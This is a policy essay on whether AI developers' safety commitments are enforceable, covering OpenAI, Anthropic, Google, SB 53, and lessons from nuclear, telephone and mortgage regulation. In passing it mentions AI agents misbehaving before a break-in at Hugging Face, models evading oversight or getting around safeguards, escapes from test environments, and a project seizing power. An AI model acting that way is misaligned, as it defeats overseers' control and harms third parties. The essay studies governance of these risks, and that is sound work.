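How strongly a commitment binds depends as much on its wording as on its legal form. A company can't easily delete a commitment to benefit humanity from its certificate of incorporation, but it can describe almost anything it does as serving that purpose. A contract to deliver 10,000 chips by a fixed date is easy to enforce, but the two parties can agree to cancel it at any time. The public, which safety promises are meant to protect, usually can't enforce any of these commitments itself.

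Consumer protection law gives public statements a little more force. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. But this kind of law punishes deception, so it may not apply to a company that openly drops a promise.

### When can shareholders sue a public benefit corporation?

If the directors of a Delaware PBC fail to balance profit against its public purpose, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue them. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

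OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it became a PBC in October 2025, so a 2% stake would have cost $10 billion. At Anthropic's listing price of $83 a share, about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million, would be enough. The listing opened this route to many more people, including campaign groups with rich donors. They would normally need to have owned shares when the directors made the decision, however.

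Winning is much harder than qualifying to sue. Delaware law protects directors whose decision was informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. Owning stock doesn't by itself make a director's decision self-interested. A board that read a safety report, discussed it and released the model anyway would probably win. Any damages would normally go to the company, so a shareholder has little financial reason to bring the case. Since 2020, a board has also been able to end its company's PBC status with the approval of a simple majority of the voting shares, unless the company's certificate requires more.

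### OpenAI's pledge to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

A year later, OpenAI (2019) required its investors and employees to sign agreements that its duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Those contracts made it harder for investors to complain if OpenAI gave up profits to help a rival, but they didn't give the rival or the public a right to demand that help.

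The attorneys general made OpenAI's PBC adopt the Charter as its principles in 2025. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argued that the pledge would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. A state could object if OpenAI renounced the Charter, but would find it much harder to persuade a judge that a particular rival was safety-conscious, aligned with the right values and more likely than not to succeed.

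OpenAI hasn't announced that it has dropped the pledge, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026. But Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles* without repeating the pledge. He mentioned only that OpenAI might need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" before going further, and said the company had to be ready to update its positions as it learned more. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praised competition for driving progress and preventing concentrated power. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the pledge and explain how it would carry it out.

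If OpenAI kept its promise, it would help create a dominant project, because the leader would lose a competitor and gain OpenAI's staff and compute. The case-by-case agreement would be the best chance to impose conditions. OpenAI could insist on outside audits or shared control of the chips before handing anything over, and the leader would have a reason to accept.

### The profit cap

OpenAI introduced its profit cap in 2019, when it needed billions of dollars from investors but still wanted most of the value of AGI to go to humanity. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected lower caps for later investors. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated those caps with each investor, and Altman said they were in single digits by 2021.

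*The Economist* reported in 2023 that a rule change would let OpenAI's profit cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. OpenAI then abolished the cap in its October 2025 restructuring. The nonprofit received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price grows at least tenfold within 15 years.

Whether that was a good exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had limited investors and staff to $1 trillion in total, and ignore the extra shares.

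| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Almost nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The stake is worth more to the nonprofit than the cap if OpenAI is merely very successful, but less if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the caps or the full terms of the extra shares, so outsiders can't calculate the real break-even point. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the tenfold target gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution, although its committee is supposed to stop unsafe releases.

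Altman told employees in May 2025 that OpenAI's cap on investor profits had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. By that reasoning, a cap would make sense again if a dominant project emerged, but that project's shareholders would then have far more to lose by accepting a cap.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A frontier safety framework sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or halts. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with similar documents.

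Anthropic's original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, said that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

Anthropic's general commitment to pause always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how that exception grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a competitor was about to reach one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the general commitment altogether.

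Anthropic (2026) argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It added that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might not be able to meet the strictest security requirements without their help.

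Some of the policy's history supports Anthropic's complaint about measurement. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. If the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that the risks were under control. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a more demanding one. Anthropic may have learned that the old threshold was unworkable, or it may have changed the threshold because its models were approaching it, and the dates don't show which.

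Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and pointed out that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They preferred an honest policy to a promise they expected Anthropic to break. The new policy also added regular reports on overall risk, which cover some models used only inside the company.

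Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a promise that applies if the company has a clear lead. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that helps to double the pace of AI progress.

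This is the promise that would apply if Anthropic became a dominant project. But Anthropic itself judges how capable its model is, how far behind its competitors are, and whether the evidence is clear. It has a reason to find the evidence unclear if a pause would cost it billions.

Anthropic can also change its policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes strengthened outside checks. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Other changes narrowed a requirement close to the time it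 applied. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its stricter security standard, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from that standard, on the grounds that the relevant threats didn't require it.

### Google's conditions on DeepMind and weapons

When Google bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, its founders reportedly got Google to agree not to use their technology for military purposes and to have an ethics board oversee it. Google never disclosed who sat on the board. The founders later sought a more independent legal structure for DeepMind, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Even if the original conditions were in a contract, the people best placed to enforce them now worked for Google.

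In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on software that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google then let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed those exclusions in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, another Google executive, explained the change by citing global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together to support national security. They added that Google would still follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

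Staff pressure produced Google's pledge, and no outsider had a clear right to enforce it once that pressure weakened. In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, far fewer than protested in 2018.

### What did Musk v. Altman settle?

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the most direct attempt to enforce an AI company's founding mission in court. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $44 million between 2015 and 2017, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He sued in August 2024, after starting a competing company, xAI.

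Two claims reached the jury. One was breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI's leaders had diverted money given for a charitable purpose. The other was unjust enrichment, meaning that they had kept benefits it would be unfair to keep. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had sued because he didn't get his way.

In May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit was three years. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

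Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors in Musk's suit against OpenAI stopped at the first question on the verdict form and never decided whether the company had abandoned its mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also didn't reach the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's argument that Musk's attempts to hire away its staff should count against him.

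The case therefore settled little about when a donor can enforce a founding mission, but it shows that a claim can fail on timing before anyone examines the conduct. Companies often move away from a mission in small steps, so a donor may lack the evidence to sue after the first step and be too late once the pattern is obvious. State attorneys general are usually in a better position because they can demand information before suing.

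Even so, the trial produced information that OpenAI hadn't volunteered, including testimony about how its safety committee worked. *OpenAI Report Card* also cites trial documents on the business interests of OpenAI's leaders. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it.

### How SB 53 makes a published policy enforceable

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The requirement covers developers that pass the law's compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside assessors, protect model weights and manage the risks of internal use.

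A developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it. Developers must also publish risk assessments before releasing powerful new models and give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of internal models. As Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill, they must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Only the attorney general can sue for these violations, and the maximum fine is $1 million, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

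The law sets the topics a safety framework must cover, but the developer writes most of the promises and can change them. After a material change, the developer has up to 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. How the developer interprets its framework also matters. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

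In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in addition to its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses the new document to meet what it calls "baseline legal requirements" in California and Europe. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the old one.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the most dangerous capabilities | Stop further development until safeguards are ready | Don't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
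| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on tests | OpenAI "may" consult them |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Not a tracked category | Covered, though the approach is exploratory |

The first three differences support the critics. The gap on internal models matters most for a dominant project, and OpenAI's wording there looks narrower than the law's. California requires developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and gives models that evade oversight as one example. OpenAI's framework covers internal models only for that risk, and only "in some cases".

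The legal framework is broader on the last two differences, since it covers smaller disasters and an additional kind of harm. OpenAI (2026) also answered that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond what the law required. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 when Astra approached the voluntary framework's highest danger level for hacking. But that framework didn't specify the safeguards a model at that level needed. OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached it, and by early September it still hadn't updated the text.

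### Does legal force weaken promises?

A company has a financial reason to keep its boldest promises out of a legal document. Suppose a pledge to halt development earns $1 billion of goodwill wherever the company publishes it. Putting the pledge in the enforceable framework adds the risk of a $1 million fine and may earn nothing extra. That fine is far too small to make the company honour the pledge if doing so would cost $10 billion. But it may be enough to make the company move the pledge to a voluntary document, because moving it costs nothing.

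Anthropic similarly uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the legal requirements and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two leading developers have therefore kept some of their most demanding promises outside the documents that California can enforce.

There is less evidence that giving safety policies legal force led companies to promise less overall. Anthropic made its largest retreat in its voluntary policy, and the company blamed competition, measurement and politics, not legal liability. No comparable law applied to Google's weapons pledge. OpenAI last revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53. That revision already allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Competition seems to have weakened these promises more than SB 53 has, although that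 law is less than a year old.

Legislators could set the minimum content of safety policies, so that companies couldn't avoid a duty by editing their own policy. OpenAI has asked California to add shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. It has also proposed a federal framework based on SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A company that already has these safeguards benefits when its rivals must adopt them, so its support doesn't show that it would accept rules that would slow it down.

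A dominant project could also make its promises harder to abandon once they become difficult to keep, which is when time inconsistency makes them least reliable. It could put a promise like Anthropic's pledge to delay when far ahead into its certificate of incorporation, and require a 12-month wait before any change that loosened the promise took effect. A project that reached the danger level would then have to pause under the old terms while it argued for new ones. The wait could also keep a rule in force after it proved harmful, so an independent body would need the power to approve urgent exceptions. Changes that tightened the promise could take effect immediately.

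## What did the overseers of nuclear power, telephones and mortgage finance learn?

A legal minimum for safety policies helps only if a public authority can enforce it against a project the country relies on. American officials have faced this enforcement problem in nuclear power, telephones and mortgage finance. Each time, they took 16 to 35 years to reach a reform that dealt with it.

| Industry | Starting point | Main reform | Years between |
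|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1956: Congress's staff consider separating safety regulation from promotion, and advise against it | 1974: Congress separates them | 18 |
| Telephones | 1949: the government sues to split up the Bell System | 1984: Bell gives up its local companies | 35 |
| Mortgage finance | 1992: Congress creates a regulator with a budget that Congress sets each year | 2008: Congress replaces it with a stronger one | 16 |

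The late reforms were still useful because reactors, telephone networks and mortgages change slowly. With AI, there may not be time for such delays. At OpenAI in 2026, less than two months passed between the first signs that agents were misbehaving and the break-in at Hugging Face.

### An agency that promoted what it regulated

In 1946 Congress gave the federal government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology and put a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge. In 1954 it opened the technology to private companies, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would overtake America in civilian nuclear power. The AEC now had to make weapons, encourage companies to build reactors and protect the public from those reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that these duties were incompatible within one agency. Walker and Wellock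 wrote it as official historians of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work.

The conflict became public in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that it had too little information to be confident the reactor would be safe there. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC offered the experts' report to its congressional oversight committee only if members kept it confidential, and it refused to give Michigan's governor a copy.

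The commissioners then approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. One of the three admitted that the commission wouldn't ordinarily issue a permit so early, but said waiting might delay a very important programme. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though without harming the public.

After the dispute, the committee's staff considered giving responsibility for safety to a separate agency but advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead gave the expert panel a basis in law, made its reports on licence applications public and required hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because their sponsor had attached them to a bill that gave reactor owners government-backed accident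 insurance. A government could bargain with an AI project in the same way, for example by making outside audits a condition of permits for new data centres.

### Safety staff without money or facts

Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as much to do. Manufacturers were also designing plants of up to 1,000 megawatts when their operating experience came from plants of 200 megawatts or less.

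Experts had trusted the thick building around a small reactor to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. In 1967 an Atomic Energy Commission task force concluded that the building around a large reactor might not hold it in. Public safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had fully tested under the conditions of a major accident.

The regulatory staff couldn't order the missing tests themselves because the AEC's reactor development division ran the safety research, according to an official NRC history. The regulators and the expert panel wanted a study of designs that could withstand a meltdown if emergency cooling failed, but the division's head, Milton Shaw, and his staff ignored their appeals. The division also didn't always tell the regulators what its projects cost or when they would finish.

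The most important project was a small reactor from which researchers would deliberately drain the coolant. It fell years behind schedule. Poor management by a contractor, a redesign and government-wide budget cuts all contributed, but the AEC also moved money from this kind of research to its favourite project, a reactor that would produce more fuel than it used.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran a preliminary test on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. They let the coolant escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that emergency cooling would fail, but the result cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict what would happen in an accident. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep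 the test secret, even from its overseers in Congress, because it feared the news would delay licences and weaken support for its new reactor. The AEC's eventual hearings on emergency cooling took 135 days, and its own experts disagreed in public.

Walker and Wellock credit the AEC's regulators with making cautious assumptions and imposing requirements that the industry opposed. But the agency's leaders found it easier to assume that someone would solve a safety problem later than that companies would build reactors without encouragement. A government that ran its own AI project would put its safety staff in much the same position, especially if they had to ask the developers for computing power to run their tests.

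### Why Congress divided the AEC

By the early 1970s, critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. Their complaints contributed to the split, but so did the Arab oil embargo of 1973, after which President Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, and presumably license them faster. Dividing the AEC therefore appealed both to people who wanted stricter regulation and to people who wanted more reactors.

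*Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, called the regulatory division of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) "weak and undernourished". In 1969 the division received $9 million of the $239 million that the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors, or 3.8%. By 1974 its share had risen to 14%. The division's only laboratory was worth $1.7 million, while the whole AEC owned technical facilities worth $9.7 billion.

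If an AI project spent $40 billion a year on development, even the 1974 ratio would put its regulator's budget at about $6.5 billion. Checking a model may cost much less than building it, so the ratio isn't a target. But no government testing institute for AI has a budget close to that.

The original bill would have made the new regulator depend on outside contractors and the development agency's staff for its safety research. The committee thought this would not fully separate the regulator from the development agency. It proposed giving the regulator a research office with its own staff, and guaranteed access to the developers' information and laboratories.

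President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). A separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over development. The NRC survived an attempt to dismantle it in the early 1980s.

The split gave regulators the final say on safety, but it didn't ensure that they looked for the right dangers. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half of the core melted. Very little radioactivity got out. Regulators and manufacturers had mainly prepared for a large pipe to break, not for a small fault that operators made worse. Similar malfunctions had already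 happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and circulated them.

The NRC responded by stationing at least two inspectors at every site and creating an office to study data from working plants. Both ideas would suit an AI project. Embedded evaluators resemble resident inspectors, although the NRC's inspectors have a legal right to be on site. An office that collected reports of near misses could have helped OpenAI connect its early warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

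### Utilities that inspect one another

After Three Mile Island, the utilities themselves founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect their plants. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes an unusual arrangement in which the utilities oversee INPO but have also given it ample authority to put pressure on any of them. They accepted this because one company's failure would affect them all. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

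A simple calculation shows why they would pay for it. INPO had 27 members when the NRC described it. Suppose an accident at one of them would cost each of the others $500 million in shutdowns and new rules. If INPO's pressure on a careless member lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, each of the other 26 saves an expected $5 million. Their combined saving is $130 million, much more than it costs to lend INPO some engineers.

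INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers from other utilities, who know from their own work what a badly run plant looks like. They watch the staff for about two weeks and then rate the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the reports confidential but discusses the results at a yearly meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly rated company has to face the people whose businesses it is endangering. A poor rating can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, that requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

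American law also makes reactor owners share the cost of an accident. If the damage exceeds the plant's insurance, every owner must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns. The NRC has covered the possible burden of these payments in a report to Congress.

Peer pressure has not always been enough. INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the utility's directors a scathing assessment, and its top executives left within months. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC, because utilities knew the NRC could close plants and would step in if their own efforts failed.

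### Did plants become safer?

American nuclear plants improved a great deal after 1979. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. Plants produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility joined, so researchers have no comparable group of plants that INPO didn't inspect. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same period, and operators gained experience. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gave most of the credit to the utilities' own teams and named INPO, the insurer and two other industry bodies as important supports.

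Profit may have helped too. From the late 1990s, many utilities sold their reactors to companies that earned money only when the plants were running. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety didn't get worse after the sales and that some measures improved, although some officials had feared that the new owners would neglect safety. A reactor that keeps breaking down loses money, so careful maintenance often pays for itself. An AI model that gets around its safeguards can still finish its work, and may finish faster, so its developer has less commercial reason to fix the problem.

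The inspections also missed serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. INPO's teams had been visiting the plant, and the NRC's resident inspectors had been working there, while the steel corroded.

Outsiders can't easily judge INPO's work because they can't read its reports. The NRC can see them, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency didn't have to release them to a campaign group. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid, and it spares a company public embarrassment while it fixes a fault. But it also leaves the public relying on INPO and the NRC, which work closely together. They jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), America's official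 account of its nuclear safety for other governments.

Smaller AI developers would have a motive to inspect a dominant project, since an accident there could bring harsh rules for everyone. But they would understand its systems less well, and the project could reasonably suspect them of trying to steal its methods. If the law required the project to buy insurance, an insurer could supply some of the financial pressure, although no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes.

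INPO could also compare plants by counting the same events at each one. AI has no agreed list of such events, but a regulator could start one with escapes from test environments, failures of monitoring software and unauthorized uses of a model. With only one project to oversee, the regulator could compare counts from year to year, but it would struggle to tell whether a rise came from worse conduct, heavier use or more honest reporting. Counting minor events would also do little to reveal a leader's plan to seize power, which might produce no incidents until it succeeded.

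### A telephone company that supplied the figures

Telephone regulators could measure many things, but they depended on the Bell System for most of the numbers. Bell's parent company, AT&T, owned or controlled 98% of America's long-distance facilities and 85% of its local ones in the mid-1950s. AT&T's local companies bought their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric, which made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment. A third subsidiary, Bell Labs, did the research.

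State commissions and, from 1934, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limited Bell's return on its investment, so the cost of equipment affected how much Bell could charge customers. Suppose Western Electric makes a switchboard for $100 and sells it to a local Bell company for $130. Western keeps the extra $30. If the regulator allows an 8% return, the local company can also charge its customers another $2.40 a year, because its recorded investment is $30 higher. To detect the markup, the regulator would have to know what another manufacturer would have charged, and hardly any others were selling to Bell.

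Bell produced comparisons in which Western's prices were lower than other manufacturers', so this doesn't prove that Western overcharged. But the regulators had few ways to check. For its first three decades, the FCC mostly settled long-distance rates in private talks with AT&T. It didn't begin a full formal investigation of those rates until 1965. Two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T later testified that the agency had never been able to enforce the law against the company effectively.

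An overseer of a dominant AI project would likewise have no rival's costs to compare with the project's claims about the cost of a safeguard, so it would need its own engineers and chips to check those claims.

### The 1956 decree

In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Defense Department helped to prevent this. AT&T's Bell Labs had worked on radar during the Second World War, and AT&T ran a laboratory that developed nuclear weapons. With the department's support, AT&T got the lawsuit frozen in 1952 because of the Korean War. The defence secretary later warned the attorney general that separating Western Electric from AT&T would harm the country's vital interests.

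The attorney general asked Bell to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In 1954 AT&T proposed licensing its patents, and the government accepted a similar settlement in January 1956. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and its later ones for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. In return, it kept Western Electric.

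Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect of the free licences by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's old ones. They compared about 4,500 Bell patents with some 70,000 others of the same age and type that inventors had previously cited equally often. Over five years, citations of the Bell patents rose by 17%. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those by large, established companies by only about 6%.

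The increase came entirely from outside the telephone equipment industry, the subject of the lawsuit. New manufacturers could now use Bell's inventions, but the local Bell companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. In the version they published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting rise in innovation only in other markets. A House subcommittee was harsher in 1959, calling the decree "devoid of merit" as a remedy for monopoly.

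This is a warning about one half-measure for AI, making the leader sell its older models to rivals. Companies in other fields might build useful products with those models, but access to them wouldn't create a serious competitor if the leader still controlled most of the chips or the best route to customers.

The ban on other businesses worked better as a restraint. Bell mostly kept to it for 28 years, partly because competitors would have noticed at once if it had started selling computers. A court or legislature could similarly ban a dominant AI project from trading shares, running news services or working for political campaigns. But hidden uses of its internal models would be harder to spot than a new product, so inspectors would need access to its records.

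### Why the government broke up Bell in 1984

From the late 1960s, the FCC allowed a little competition. Customers could attach other companies' devices to their telephones, and a company called MCI could sell long-distance services. Both changes required Bell's cooperation, but Bell made customers rent a protective device before connecting another manufacturer's equipment and limited MCI's access to its local networks. Regulators could order Bell to behave better, but each dispute took years, and Bell could raise a new technical objection in the next one.

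The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974. The Defense Department again asked it to drop the case, but this time the Justice Department's antitrust chief refused. In 1982, after months of trial, AT&T agreed to give up its local companies, which became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept long-distance services, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The regional companies no longer had a reason to favour AT&T over MCI, so regulators didn't have to detect such favouritism.

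AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about 55% ten years later. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that American telecommunications patents rose by about a fifth after the break-up, mainly because of companies outside the old Bell System. But long-distance calls had been subsidising local service, and many households' monthly bills went up.

The telephone case is the most discouraging of the three for anyone hoping to keep a dominant project whole. Officials tried rate regulation, a patent decree and orders to cooperate, and eventually broke the company up. But their main aim was to let competitors in. An overseer trying to stop a dangerous training run would have a narrower task, and two AI companies could each be dangerous even if they competed fairly.

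The government could also spend decades on the telephone problem without risking an irreversible disaster, though customers overpaid and inventors lost opportunities in the meantime. The Defense Department's role applies more readily to AI, since a dominant project could use the argument that saved Bell in the 1950s.

### How two mortgage companies kept their regulator weak

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American banks, which gives the banks money to lend again. They keep some of the loans and bundle others into investments, guaranteeing to pay if borrowers don't. Congress created both companies, but by the 1990s private shareholders owned them. Investors assumed the government would rescue the companies in a crisis, so the companies could borrow cheaply. The Congressional Budget Office put the value of that assumed backing at more than $10 billion in 2000.

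In 1992 Congress gave Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac a new financial safety regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight. The two companies paid for it, but it could spend only what Congress approved each year, whereas the main banking regulators set their own budgets. The law also fixed low minimum levels of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before lenders suffer. The office could take temporary control of a failing company but couldn't close it down. It was supposed to write a more demanding capital rule by the end of 1994 but didn't finish it until 2001.

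This design gave the companies an obvious place to apply pressure. They reported spending more than $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008, a tiny sum compared with the value of the government's backing. Fannie Mae also opened dozens of local offices that worked with members of Congress on housing projects. Politicians of both parties wanted more people to own homes, so they had reason to help the companies even without donations.

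Fannie Mae's regulator had a budget of roughly $30 million a year in the early 2000s. Fannie Mae paid its chief executive, Franklin Raines, more than $90 million between 1998 and 2003, much of it for meeting profit targets. When the regulator began to examine Fannie's accounts, the company's managers had lobbyists seek an official investigation of the regulator. According to the regulator's 2006 report, they also tried to get Congress to withhold some of the regulator's funding until it had a new director.

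The examination went ahead anyway. It found that Fannie had manipulated its accounts, and the company agreed to pay a $400 million penalty in 2006. Even a weak regulator could win when it had documents proving a clear breach, but it did much worse with dangerous behaviour that was legal. By the end of 2007, Fannie and Freddie had only about $1 of capital for every $75 of mortgages they owned or guaranteed, so losses of 1.3% could wipe them out. In July 2008, with house prices falling, the regulator still described both companies as adequately capitalised, which was correct under the legal standard.

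AI laws that rely on a fixed computing threshold could fail in the same way. The regulator would need the power to raise its requirements without waiting for the legislature, and a budget that the project's allies couldn't cut. A levy on the project would help only if the regulator could set and spend it without a yearly vote.

### A takeover in one weekend

Congress made those changes on 30 July 2008. A new body, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, could collect its own funding from the companies, raise their capital requirements and close them down if they failed. The reform came too late to prevent a collapse, and on 6 September the agency took control of both companies to keep them from failing. The Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion, and the companies later paid it more than that in dividends.

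The takeover went smoothly. The agency assumed the powers of the directors and shareholders, replaced both chief executives, and kept the companies running when markets opened on Monday. When OpenAI's directors tried to replace their chief executive in 2023, the staff revolted. The mortgage regulator had several advantages: the companies urgently needed the Treasury's money, no rival was ready to hire all their employees, and another manager could run the business without any secret knowledge.

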